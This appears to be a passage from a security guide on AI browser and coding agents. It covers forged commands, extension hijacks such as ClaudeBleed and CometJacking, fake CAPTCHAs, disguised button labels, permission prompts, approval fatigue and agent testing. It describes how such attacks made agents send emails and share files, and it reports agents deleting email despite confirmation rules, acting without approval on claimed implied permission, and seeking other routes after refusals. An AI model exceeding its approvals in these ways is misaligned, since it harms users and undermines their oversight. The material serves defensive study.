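ToolGuardian examines a tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in a mock environment and, if available, its source code. It turns this evidence into simple facts, such as "reads database records" or "contacts a server not named in the description". A logic program then applies written rules to the facts and reports which rules led to each decision.

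The researchers tested 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and eight were malicious versions of real tools with their descriptions unchanged.

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Description and system requests | 5 | 0 |
| The same, plus behaviour in the mock environment | 6 | 0 |
| The same, plus source code | 7 | 2 |

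Given only descriptions, ToolGuardian rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones, so descriptions alone did not help it tell them apart in this test. Its best result came without the source code, when it made 14 of 16 decisions correctly (88%). Reading the code exposed one more malicious tool but also revealed powerful functions in two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen, which such a tool may legitimately need to do.

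ToolGuardian reduced usefulness more than the rejections alone suggest, because it didn't admit any harmless tool without restrictions at any level of evidence. A company would have to find out which restrictions each tool could work under, or its agents would lose functions they need.

In a second test, ToolGuardian classified all 20 task scenarios correctly, including eight with several steps. One case combined a database query tool with a tool that updates GitHub projects. Each tool was harmless on its own and each call suited its task, but ToolGuardian blocked the sequence because it would have sent database records to an outside service. A version written in ordinary code wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios when the researchers removed its rules about combinations. This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that reviewing tools one at a time misses most dangerous combinations.

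The perfect score is weak evidence of how ToolGuardian would perform elsewhere, because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, as they acknowledge. A mistaken rule also gives the same wrong answer every time, and they warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

### When the rules allow what the attacker wants

Suppose the fake receipt makes the expense agent claim 84 euros for the 48-euro meal. The policy allows claims of up to 100 euros on the expense site, so Progent allows the call. Progent has enforced the policy correctly, but the agent, like Hardy's compiler, has misused a permission it was given.

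Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope any attack that uses only the permissions a task needs. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing, both of which steered the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, so the measured rates don't cover attacks of this kind. The problem is larger for a coding agent, which needs permission to edit code. A rule limiting which files it may edit doesn't stop it from introducing a security flaw into those files.

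Tighter rules can leave fewer harmful actions available, but they also block more legitimate work. If the employee's limit were 50 euros, the false claim would fail, but so would a genuine claim for a 60-euro train ticket. Labels that record where data came from could flag the amount instead, but they would also interrupt her for honest receipts. The host application could also compare the amount with her company card statement, if it can get the statement from the bank without going through the agent.

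Where no such check is possible, the rules should at least limit the total loss. A cap of 100 euros per claim does little if the agent can submit any number of claims. Adding a limit of ten claims a month would cap the total at 1,000 euros a month, even if hostile text controlled every claim.

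## Guarding against fake screens and commands the user did not give

Many limits on an agent are based on the user's request. Progent writes its first policy from that request, and Chrome's critic checks each planned action against it. If a stranger can submit a request in the user's name, the policy will permit what the stranger wants and the critic won't flag it. Training the model to give the user's request more authority than text from a web page doesn't help either, because the model will treat the stranger's request as the user's.

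A fake screen can cause harm even when every command is genuine. An employee might type her password into a copy of her assistant's panel, or her agent might click a button that does something other than its label suggests. Defences therefore need to include a reliable way to recognise the real screen, as well as a check on who sent each command to catch forgeries.

### How a command can arrive without the user

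Forever Security, the company behind the EMBRACE findings, describes an AI browser as a body and a brain. The body runs inside the browser and can see the screen, open files and act, while the brain runs on the vendor's servers. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), the body accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. An attacker who can send commands through that page doesn't have to hide instructions in a document and hope the model follows them.

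Commands can reach the agent without the user by three main routes:

- **Links.** Some assistants let a web address carry a ready-made request, so that opening the link starts a conversation.
- **Other extensions.** Browsers let extensions run scripts on web pages, including the page from which an agent takes its orders.
- **Trusted addresses.** A product may accept messages from any page whose address matches a rule, whoever wrote the script that sends them.

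Browsers also keep pages from different origins in separate processes. Lee, Keum and colleagues point out in *Site Isolation is Dead* that agents often have to work across those boundaries, which creates new security risks. Each channel between a page and an agent therefore needs its own checks.

### Requests inside links

CometJacking, an attack LayerX published in October 2025, required the user of Perplexity's Comet browser to open one link. The link could arrive in an email or on a website, and the page it opened needed no hostile content because Comet treated part of the web address as a request from the user. LayerX used this to take emails and calendar entries from connected accounts, and Perplexity's safeguard against sending out sensitive data did not stop the transfer.

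LayerX reported the flaw in late August 2025, but Perplexity saw no danger in it and marked the report "Not Applicable". A Perplexity spokesperson later told TIME that the report had been poorly worded, and that the company had since found the problem independently and patched it. The spokesperson said nobody had exploited the flaw.

A web address can also mislead an agent that only reads it. In their review of 2025, Chaikin and Sahib list HashJack, a technique published by Cato Networks that hides instructions in the final part of the address. HashJack is indirect prompt injection, so the usual defences for untrusted content can help if the host application also treats the address as untrusted. Those defences would not have helped against CometJacking, where the hostile text had the authority of the user's own request.

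The same review describes Tainted Memories, a flaw in ChatGPT Atlas that let attackers add instructions to the assistant's long-term memory. It relied on *cross-site request forgery*, in which a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. The instructions persisted between sessions. After a flaw like this, a software update may not be enough, because the user also has to find and delete whatever the attacker stored.

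### Two address checks in Claude's Chrome extension

Anthropic's Chrome extension accepted requests from web pages so that the company's site could run a demonstration for new users. Two flaws could have let attackers misuse this route, and the second shows why the fix for the first was too narrow.

The first flaw, ShadowPrompt, became public in March 2026. Any website could exploit it as soon as a user of the extension visited, without a click or a permission prompt. Koi, the security company that found it, explains that the extension accepted requests from every address under claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a flawed component from Arkose Labs that let outside websites send requests to the extension. An attacker could read the user's Google Drive, export their conversations with Claude, send email in their name and steal a token that gave lasting access to their Google account.

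Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic restricted the extension to the exact address of Claude's main site. Arkose Labs repaired its component on 19 February, which also protected people who still had an older version of the extension. Koi retested five days later and found no remaining problem. It advises users to have version 1.0.41 or later.

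Checking the site's exact address did not protect users from ClaudeBleed, a flaw made public in May 2026. The maker of another extension in the same browser could exploit it, and that extension needed no special permissions. It could run a script on Claude's own site and send messages to the Claude extension, which checked the site's address but not which script had sent them. LayerX used the flaw to share a private Drive file with an outsider, send an email, and copy source code from a private GitHub repository.

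LayerX reported ClaudeBleed on 27 April. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the issue and would remove the part of the extension that received the messages. The version it released on 6 May kept that part but required the user to approve sensitive actions in Claude's side panel, where another extension can't click. LayerX calls the fix partial because it found that a hostile extension could start a session in the mode where Claude acts without asking, even if the user had chosen to approve each action.

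The Hacker News (2026) reported that another extension could still forge the click that starts certain preset tasks in Claude, although the user had to approve these tasks in the default mode. It said no patch existed as of 14 July.

### Trusted panels that run a web page

Chrome's Gemini assistant runs in a panel at the side of the browser. The panel loads the same web app that users can open in a tab, but Chrome gives the panel's copy extra powers, such as reading local files and taking screenshots. Extensions are allowed to change the app in a tab, which gives them no unusual powers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that extensions could also change the copy in the panel. Chrome had not protected the panel from extensions as it does other privileged parts of the browser.

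Exploiting the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, required a malicious extension with basic permissions and a user who opened Gemini. The extension could then read files on the computer, turn on the camera and microphone without consent, and take screenshots of other sites. Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025. Google fixed it in early January 2026, in Chrome 143.0.7499.192, and the details were published in March.

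Forever Security then tried the same idea on four more products and published the results in September 2026 as BragJack. The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. The Hacker News gives these results, including the original Chrome flaw:

| Product | Control of the agent | Local files | Other access | Public record of the flaw |
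|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | Fixed in January 2026 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | No CVE |
| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | Fixed on 2 July 2026, in version 150.0.4078.48 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | No CVE |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | No CVE |

The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever's own account. But the company received a bounty for each, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 for Comet, which suggests that the vendors took the reports seriously. Without a CVE entry, an assessor has no public list of affected versions and should ask the vendor which version contains a fix.

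Severity scores are a poor guide to how serious these flaws are for a particular user. The Chrome flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 and the Edge flaw 4.2, but of the two, only the Edge flaw let an extension control the agent. For an employee whose browser is signed in to her email and work systems, control of the agent may matter more than access to the camera.

### How much protection the need for an extension gives

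ClaudeBleed, BragJack and the Chrome flaw all require a hostile extension running in the user's browser. Unit 42 acknowledges that security teams have often paid little attention to such attacks for this reason. An extension with broad permissions can steal data from web pages without an agent, so it is unclear how much risk these flaws add.

These flaws add most to an attacker's access when the extension has few permissions of its own. ClaudeBleed let an extension with no permissions reach mail and private code, so a store reviewer or careful user checking its permissions would have found no warning. The Chrome flaw went further, giving the attacker access to the disk and camera outside the browser.

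Attackers can also get malicious extensions onto people's computers fairly easily. Underhill (2026), in *900,000 Users Hit as Chrome Extensions Steal AI Chat Data*, reports that more than 900,000 Chrome users had installed extensions that posed as productivity tools and stole their conversations with AI systems. Unit 42 has seen criminals buy or take over legitimate extensions and send harmful updates to everyone who had already installed them. Checking an extension at installation would not protect a user from such an update.

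The BragJack findings are demonstrations, and The Hacker News found no sign that attackers had used the techniques. LayerX, Koi, Palo Alto Networks and Forever all sell related protection, but the fixes from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are good evidence that the flaws were real.

### Screens that deceive the user

In 2025, SquareX, another browser security company, showed that users can encounter a fake assistant sidebar. The sidebar targets the user, so it doesn't have to deceive a model. Someone who believes the advice comes from their usual assistant may follow a harmful link or enter a password, and defences inside the real agent won't detect this.

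False content in the genuine panel is worse because users can't detect it by checking that the panel is in the right place and belongs to the browser. Unit 42's demonstration extension could also make Chrome's Gemini panel display a phishing page, which imitates a trusted service to collect private information. GitHub Copilot's built-in browser could display a false web address, which raises the same problem because users rely on the address bar to detect imitations.

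Extensions can also be faked. In another SquareX demonstration, a malicious extension posed as one that comes with Comet and installed ransomware, which locks a user's files until they pay. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that the scenario was "contrived" and depended on persuading a person to load the malware manually, but it still added some protection. Perplexity's objection is a reasonable argument that the attack is unlikely, because few people manually load an extension by accident. The objection doesn't apply to a fake sidebar, which could come from an extension that the user installed for some other purpose.

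### Pages that deceive the agent

A deceptive page can mislead an agent without giving it an order. In August 2025, Guardio Labs showed that a fake CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots, could lead a shopping agent to act without its user's knowledge. According to Alger (2025), in *Agentic AI Browsers Exploited by “PromptFix” Trick Technique*, the agent could end up on malicious pages or imitation shops. Chaikin and Sahib report that in December, a Google researcher described a similar weakness in OpenAI's Operator agent, in which a fake CAPTCHA could start a file download.

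A defence that looks for instructions in untrusted text may miss a fake screen. Real websites interrupt visitors with tests, cookie notices and sign-in forms, and an agent that refused to deal with them would finish few tasks. The agent is still pursuing its user's goal and treats the fake screen as an obstacle to clear. Misleading pop-ups and duplicate form fields exploit the same tendency to do whatever the page seems to require. An agent that works from a text snapshot may fill in a field that the user can't see on the screen.

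Misleading labels can hide the effect of an action from a model that would otherwise refuse it. In LayerX's tests, Claude consistently declined to share company files with outsiders. After LayerX's extension changed the words on the page so that they no longer indicated sharing, Claude clicked the button and shared the file.

Hostile text can imitate the user. Trail of Bits tested the Comet browser for Perplexity before its launch, and one test page contained text posing as a new request from the user. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that the agent moved to a second page, opened Gmail and sent the user's emails to an address controlled by the testers. Perplexity's security lead says the review helped the company close these gaps before launch. Host applications can prevent the crudest imitations by removing anything in a page that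 resembles their own markers, but a model may also mistake a plain sentence attributed to the user for a real request.

These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they can't show how often such pages would deceive the models of late 2026.

### Checking who sent a command

For forged commands, the repair depends on what the product wrongly accepted:

| Flaw | What the product accepted | What closes the route |
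|---|---|---|
| CometJacking | A request inside a link | Waiting for the user to send the request |
| ShadowPrompt | A message from any address under claude.ai | Accepting only the one address that needs access |
| ClaudeBleed | A message from any script at that address | Identifying the sender, or taking no commands from web pages |
| The Chrome flaw and BragJack | Orders from a vendor's page that an extension had changed | Keeping other extensions out of that page |

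A link should never start a task by itself. The host application can place the request contained in the link in the message box, show where it came from and wait for the user to press a key. It can also open the conversation without memory or connected accounts, so a user who sends the request too quickly exposes little. A vendor that wants links to work in one step could limit them to searching the public web.

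Several scripts may run at the same web address, so checking the address does not show which one sent a command. LayerX recommends that products accept messages only from named extensions and require signed requests, in which the sender proves its identity with a secret. Signing works well between two programs that store their secrets separately, but less well if the secret is in a web page, because another extension running a script in that page may be able to use it. The safest choice is for the agent to take no commands from web pages and to start tasks only from the extension's own panel. Anthropic would then have to move its demonstration for new users into that panel, which seems a small drawback.

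Restricting what a command can do offers weaker protection than checking who sent it. After ClaudeBleed, Anthropic limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* quotes researchers who said this did not change who could make requests. A fixed list prevents a stranger from inventing new tasks, but if one of the listed tasks reads the user's mail, a forged request for it can still do harm.

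Products should also confirm that a click or key press came from a person. Browsers mark whether the user or a script produced each event, so a short check in code can reject the scripted ones. The check does not show whether the user understood what they clicked. It may also fail for an agent that controls the computer's mouse and keyboard, because the operating system may not distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. The host application therefore has to prevent the agent from using its approval buttons, or a deceived agent could approve its own actions.

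### Tying an approval to one action

LayerX found that Claude's extension did not firmly tie an approval to the action that needed it, so an attacker could supply both the command and the approval. LayerX recommends that each approval cover one specific action and work only once.

When the expense agent's host application asks the employee to approve a claim, it could store the expense site's origin, the amount of 48 euros and a hash of the attached receipt. Just before submission, ordinary code would compare the form with that record. If the amount had changed to 480 euros, or the page had redirected the form to another site, the application would refuse to submit it. The approval would expire after one submission, so a second claim for the same meal would need a new approval.

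The record has to describe the effect of the action. If the page's owner has put the label "Save draft" on the button that submits the claim, the employee may approve a click to save a draft and submit the claim instead. ceLLMate's approach is more reliable because it examines the request that the browser is about to send to the site's server, and changing a label doesn't change that request. However, someone has to list what each site's requests do.

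The services an agent uses can provide some protection. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) recommends that companies require a fresh sign-in for sensitive actions in services such as Drive, Gmail and GitHub, using a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey. A hijacked agent would then have to stop until the user confirmed with a fingerprint or a security key. George Gerchow, who wrote the advice, calls this the most reliable way to interrupt silent theft through an agent. It is less useful for stopping an agent from reading data, since few people would accept a fingerprint check for every email, and most of what LayerX took from its test accounts was information the user could already open.

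### Where to draw trusted controls

A web page can draw anything inside its own part of the window, including a perfect copy of a sidebar or permission prompt. It normally can't draw over the browser's toolbar, so a prompt that begins in the toolbar and overlaps the page is harder to imitate than one entirely within the page. An extension's side panel is also separate from the page, but a user who has seen it only a few times may not notice that a copy is slightly too far to the left.

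The browser should use its own code to draw the most important controls, including approval buttons, the name of the site and the list of accounts in use. Chrome's Gemini panel was in a trusted position, but its content came from a web app, so anyone who changed the app could change what the user saw there. An assistant can still use a web page for ordinary conversation, which lets the vendor update that part quickly.

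A prompt's position on the screen doesn't help users who don't know what to look for. A stronger method is to have the user open the control, for example with a key that pages and extensions can't intercept. The user then knows that the browser responded, whereas something else could have produced an unexpected prompt. This suits rare decisions, such as giving an agent access to a bank account, but would be tiresome for routine ones.

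The host application can give an agent facts that a page can't change. It can pass each page's origin to the model separately from the page's text, so that an imitation shop can't fake the origin the model receives. It can also leave the browser's toolbar out of screenshots and treat any address bar or approval button in the image as part of the page. The model may still overlook these facts, so code should check them too, for example by refusing to enter the employee's bank details on any origin except her employer's.

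### Reducing exposure before the vendor acts

Users can remove some of these risks by changing settings. Malwarebytes advises people who use Claude's extension to turn off the mode that lets it act without asking and to review their other extensions. The Hacker News points out that turning off that mode restores the approval step but does not close the route by which forged commands arrive.

A separate browser profile gives more protection, because each profile has its own extensions. If the employee runs her agent in a profile with no extension but the agent's own, an extension in her everyday profile can't run a script on the page that commands the agent. This would have blocked ClaudeBleed and BragJack, but not ShadowPrompt or CometJacking, which needed only a website or a link. The separate profile would still have limited those two attacks to the accounts she had connected to the agent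 or signed in to from that profile.

A company can enforce the same arrangement for its staff by allowing only approved extensions. It should review an extension again when it changes owner or requests new permissions. The approved list should also include the agent's own extension, with the oldest version that contains the vendor's fixes as the minimum.

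## Deciding when to ask the user and what to show

Many defences for an agent end with a *permission prompt*, a request for the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. A browser can protect the prompt from forgery and tie the answer to one action, but the prompt is useless if the user clicks "Allow" without reading it.

### How closely people read prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in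 attention is called *approval fatigue*.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing prompts with an automated check. But outside research found a similar pattern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

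Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since frequent users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more actions.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in code review. As people reviewed more code written by GitHub Copilot's agent, their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more lenient towards most of them by similar amounts. This suggests that the reviewers changed, although the agents may also have improved.

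### Which actions need a prompt

Under Google's rule for page tools, an agent assumes that a tool changes something unless it is marked read-only, so the agent might ask the user before calling a shop's unlabelled order-status tool. The rule doesn't cover tools marked read-only, but reading a bank statement may matter more to the user than changing a calendar entry, so a host application needs a separate rule for private data.

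Vendors document which actions their browser agents ask the user to confirm. The table draws on Parker's account of Chrome, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, and OpenAI's help pages. The information about the secure password form comes from a Notebookcheck report on ChatGPT's remote browser.

| Agent | Purchases | Messages | Passwords and sensitive sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Tries to pause for permission, or leaves the last step to the user | The same | Asks before signing in with Google's password manager and before opening listed banking or medical sites |
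| Claude in Chrome | Prohibited | No separate confirmation listed | Asks before entering sensitive information and before opening financial sites |
| ChatGPT's agent | Confirms "high-impact actions" | The same, if the message counts as high-impact | Pauses on financial sites to check that the user is watching; in the remote browser, the user types passwords into a secure form |

Some of these confirmations are more reliable than others. Chrome checks sensitive sites against a fixed list, so the prompt appears whatever the model outputs. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", since something has to recognise that a particular click will complete a purchase. Anthropic's guide requires explicit permission for entering sensitive information in every mode, but it also describes one mode, "Skip all approvals", as never pausing to ask. An assessor should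 test whether that mode asks before entering sensitive information.

OpenAI also lets users of its Atlas browser write their own approval checkpoints as instructions to the agent, but the agent may not always follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

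Some actions don't need the user's approval because a stricter limit, such as a sandbox, already contains them. Letting commands run freely inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This works only if the sandbox is correctly configured.

### When to ask

A host application can ask the user before the task starts, just before an action takes effect, or after the task is finished. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents left checking until the end. By then, the agent may already have sent an email or submitted a claim.

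Asking before the task lets the user approve a whole plan at once. In manual mode, Claude in Chrome lists the websites it intends to use and its approach, and works within that plan once the user approves it. People seem to review plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, although plans also contain more to disagree with.

A plan can't show what the agent will find later. An employee may approve a plan to read her July receipts and file them on the expense site, and then a fake receipt changes a 48-euro meal to 480 euros. The plan helps limit which sites and tools the agent uses, but she also needs a prompt just before submission, when the amount is known and nothing has been sent.

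Developers want agents to stop at similar points. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted a check before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted the agent to ask when its instructions were ambiguous.

### What a useful prompt contains

Some products ask little more than "Allow this action?", and many coding agents show a command on a single line. A short command doesn't always show what it will do. Running a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action.

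For the fake receipt, a vague prompt would be "The assistant wants to use the form tool. Allow?" A useful one would contain these details:

| Part of the prompt | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Submit one expense claim for 480 euros |
| Destination | Her employer's expense site, with its origin |
| Data | Meal, date, amount and one attached receipt |
| Source of the request | She asked to file her July receipts; the amount comes from an email by a sender not in her contacts |
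| Can she undo it? | Yes, until the accounts department pays |

She could notice the problem from either the amount or its source. Ordinary code should fill in these details from the pending request and records of where the data came from. If the agent's model wrote the prompt, the fake receipt could influence the wording. The last row follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

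Extra detail helps only if people can use it. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. With these comparisons, developers can see what changed without having to work it out from a command.

### How long an answer holds

An approval can cover one action, a session, a website or all future use. Broader approvals reduce interruptions but can grant far more than the user intended. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without an approval prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule that, in practice, allowed any command or almost any command.

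Claude in Chrome lets users allow one action or all actions on a site. Even after a user allows all actions, it asks before downloading files, entering sensitive information or granting authorisations. Users can withdraw a site's permission in the settings.

Withdrawing a permission is harder in some other products. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way within Claude Cowork to take back access to a folder, and old sessions kept their access if the user returned to them. Only six of the 21 proposed permission systems they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. One careless answer can therefore have lasting effects, as with trust prompts for project folders.

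A standing permission is safer if it names a recipient, a limit and an end date. For example, the employee might allow meal claims of up to 60 euros on the expense site until 31 July. A product could suggest such a rule after several similar approvals, as Yan proposes, but should not create it automatically. Repeated approvals may only show that the user was tired or busy, since participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks under time pressure.

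Refusals also need a clear scope. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, according to the same study. If the employee refuses to let the agent email a document to an outsider, the refusal should also cover sharing it through a link.

### If the user is away

If nobody answers an approval request, the host application should leave the action undone and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it stops instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

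Yan suggests running reversible actions after a short countdown unless the user cancels. This may suit moving a file to another folder, but it would be dangerous for submitting a claim, because the claim would go through without the user's consent if they were away from the screen.

Waiting prompts can also pile up, and a user who returns to 30 of them is unlikely to read each one carefully. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with simulated users. Attacks that flooded the user with requests always succeeded against one type of simulated user when there was no limit on prompts, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with limits for most designs. Limits help, but the host application should also keep high-risk requests separate and never offer one button that approves them all.

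### Predicting what a user would allow

A system could show fewer permission prompts by learning each user's preferences. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools. For each item of data, they could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

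The subject and the type of data both affected the answers. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. Within travel, they granted permanent permission for 43.9% of calendar requests, compared with 17.8% of requests for files in cloud storage, which included passport scans. Older participants gave permanent permission less often, while people more familiar with AI shared more.

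Participants often shared data that the task didn't need. They did so 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought the data was needed, and about 38% of the time when they recognized that it wasn't. A prompt that explains why a tool requests the data could therefore help, but only if the explanation is true.

The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their background, their earlier answers, and the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for always sharing on the same data. With no history of the user's decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%. When it answered only requests where it was highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

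A wrong refusal usually means an extra prompt for the user, while a wrong grant may leak data that nobody can recover. The model wrongly granted access in 15.2% of the cases where participants had chosen "never share". For employment details and travel history, the rate was 28.6%. For payment details, however, the model refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed.

The test also left out all one-time answers, which made up more than half of all decisions. These may be the hardest to predict, because the participants wanted to decide again next time. The researchers recommend letting the user decide uncertain requests and possibly excluding types of data on which people disagree. Predictions could also get worse in real use if the system learns from approvals users gave without reading the requests.

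### Letting a model approve actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model judges whether an action is safe and within the user's request. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip this check, but all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through it. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Like Chrome's critic, it therefore doesn't read hostile pages directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

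The review has two stages. A fast check errs towards blocking, then a slower one reconsiders anything the first has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together had these results:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |

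In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a piece of work doesn't necessarily authorise deleting its history. Michael and Roesner saw a milder case when the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval". The chatbot said their request had implied permission.

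In the later study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence of auto mode's own effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. In a harder test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

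Auto mode is still a probabilistic guardrail, and Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The exemption for project files also carries risk, since an editor may act on settings that the agent writes there.

### Four policies compared

Yan compared three ways of deciding when to ask the user for approval in a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

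| Policy | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model refers some actions to the user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's rules by category | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The category rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A "never" rule for private data would not have blocked anything the task required, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants felt equally in control under all three policies.

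Approval was not always a mistake in this study. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport and confirm a flight, help that many people might welcome. Participants had no real money or data at risk. The difference between category rules and model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A fourth policy is to ask the user only when an action would break a data-flow rule. SOPGuard and SPIDES both do this, and each averages fewer than two requests per completed task.

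These invented numbers illustrate how the four policies might compare. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, two of them risky. A user who sees 40 prompts has a 15% chance of noticing a risky action, compared with 35% for one who sees 12 and 60% for one who sees three. The category rules miss one risky action in ten, and the data-flow rule misses one in four, perhaps because deleting a file sends no data anywhere. The model reviews every action and recognises 85% of the risky ones.

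| Policy | Prompts a day | Risky actions reviewed | Chance of noticing | Risky actions stopped a day | Risky actions that run in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 40 | 100% | 15% | 0.30 | 34 |
| Ask by category | 12 | 90% | 35% | 0.63 | 27 |
| Ask when a data-flow rule is broken | 3 | 75% | 60% | 0.90 | 22 |
| Let a model decide | 0 | 100% | 85% | 1.70 | 6 |

If the model also wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, it would interrupt useful work about eight times in those 20 days.

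The order of the first three policies depends on the assumption that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. If the chance of noticing a risky action stayed at 15%, asking every time would stop slightly more of these actions than either of the other two policies. Yan's results give some reason to doubt the assumption, because participants who saw fewer prompts did not refuse more of the unrequested actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are about the actions that matter.

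The model would lose its lead over the data-flow rule if an attacker found wording that cut its chance of recognising a risky action to 30%, because it would then stop only 0.6 risky actions a day. Combining the two would help whether or not an attacker found such wording. At the original rates, about three risky actions would run in 20 days, and the user would see three prompts a day. This estimate assumes that the model and the user make unrelated mistakes, but a fake receipt that fools the model may also fool the employee.

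## Testing a deployed agent and responding to flaws

The model and the employee are both safeguards, but testing them separately doesn't show how often a fake receipt fools both. To find out, a tester has to run the whole system as the employee will use it, including the host application, tools, settings and permission prompts.

### Setting up the test

The test should run on a copy of her setup where mistakes do no harm. The tester creates a dummy mailbox, a dummy account on a test version of the expense site and a folder of invented receipts. The tester also puts a marker, a unique string, in each private place. If the marker from a bank statement turns up in an expense claim, the agent has moved private data. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source testing tool from Tencent that uses such markers, called canary tokens, to verify its findings.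 A marker reveals only exact copies, so the tester should also plant invented facts, such as an unusual bank balance, that would survive a paraphrase.

For each trial, the tester records whether a forbidden outcome occurred:

| Forbidden outcome | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Private data leaves its place | Outgoing traffic and all test accounts, for the markers |
| A file changes or disappears | Hashes of the folder's files before and after |
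| The agent submits a false claim | Claims stored on the test expense site |
| The agent sends a message in her name | The test mail server |
| The agent itself changes | Its memory, settings and permission rules before and after |

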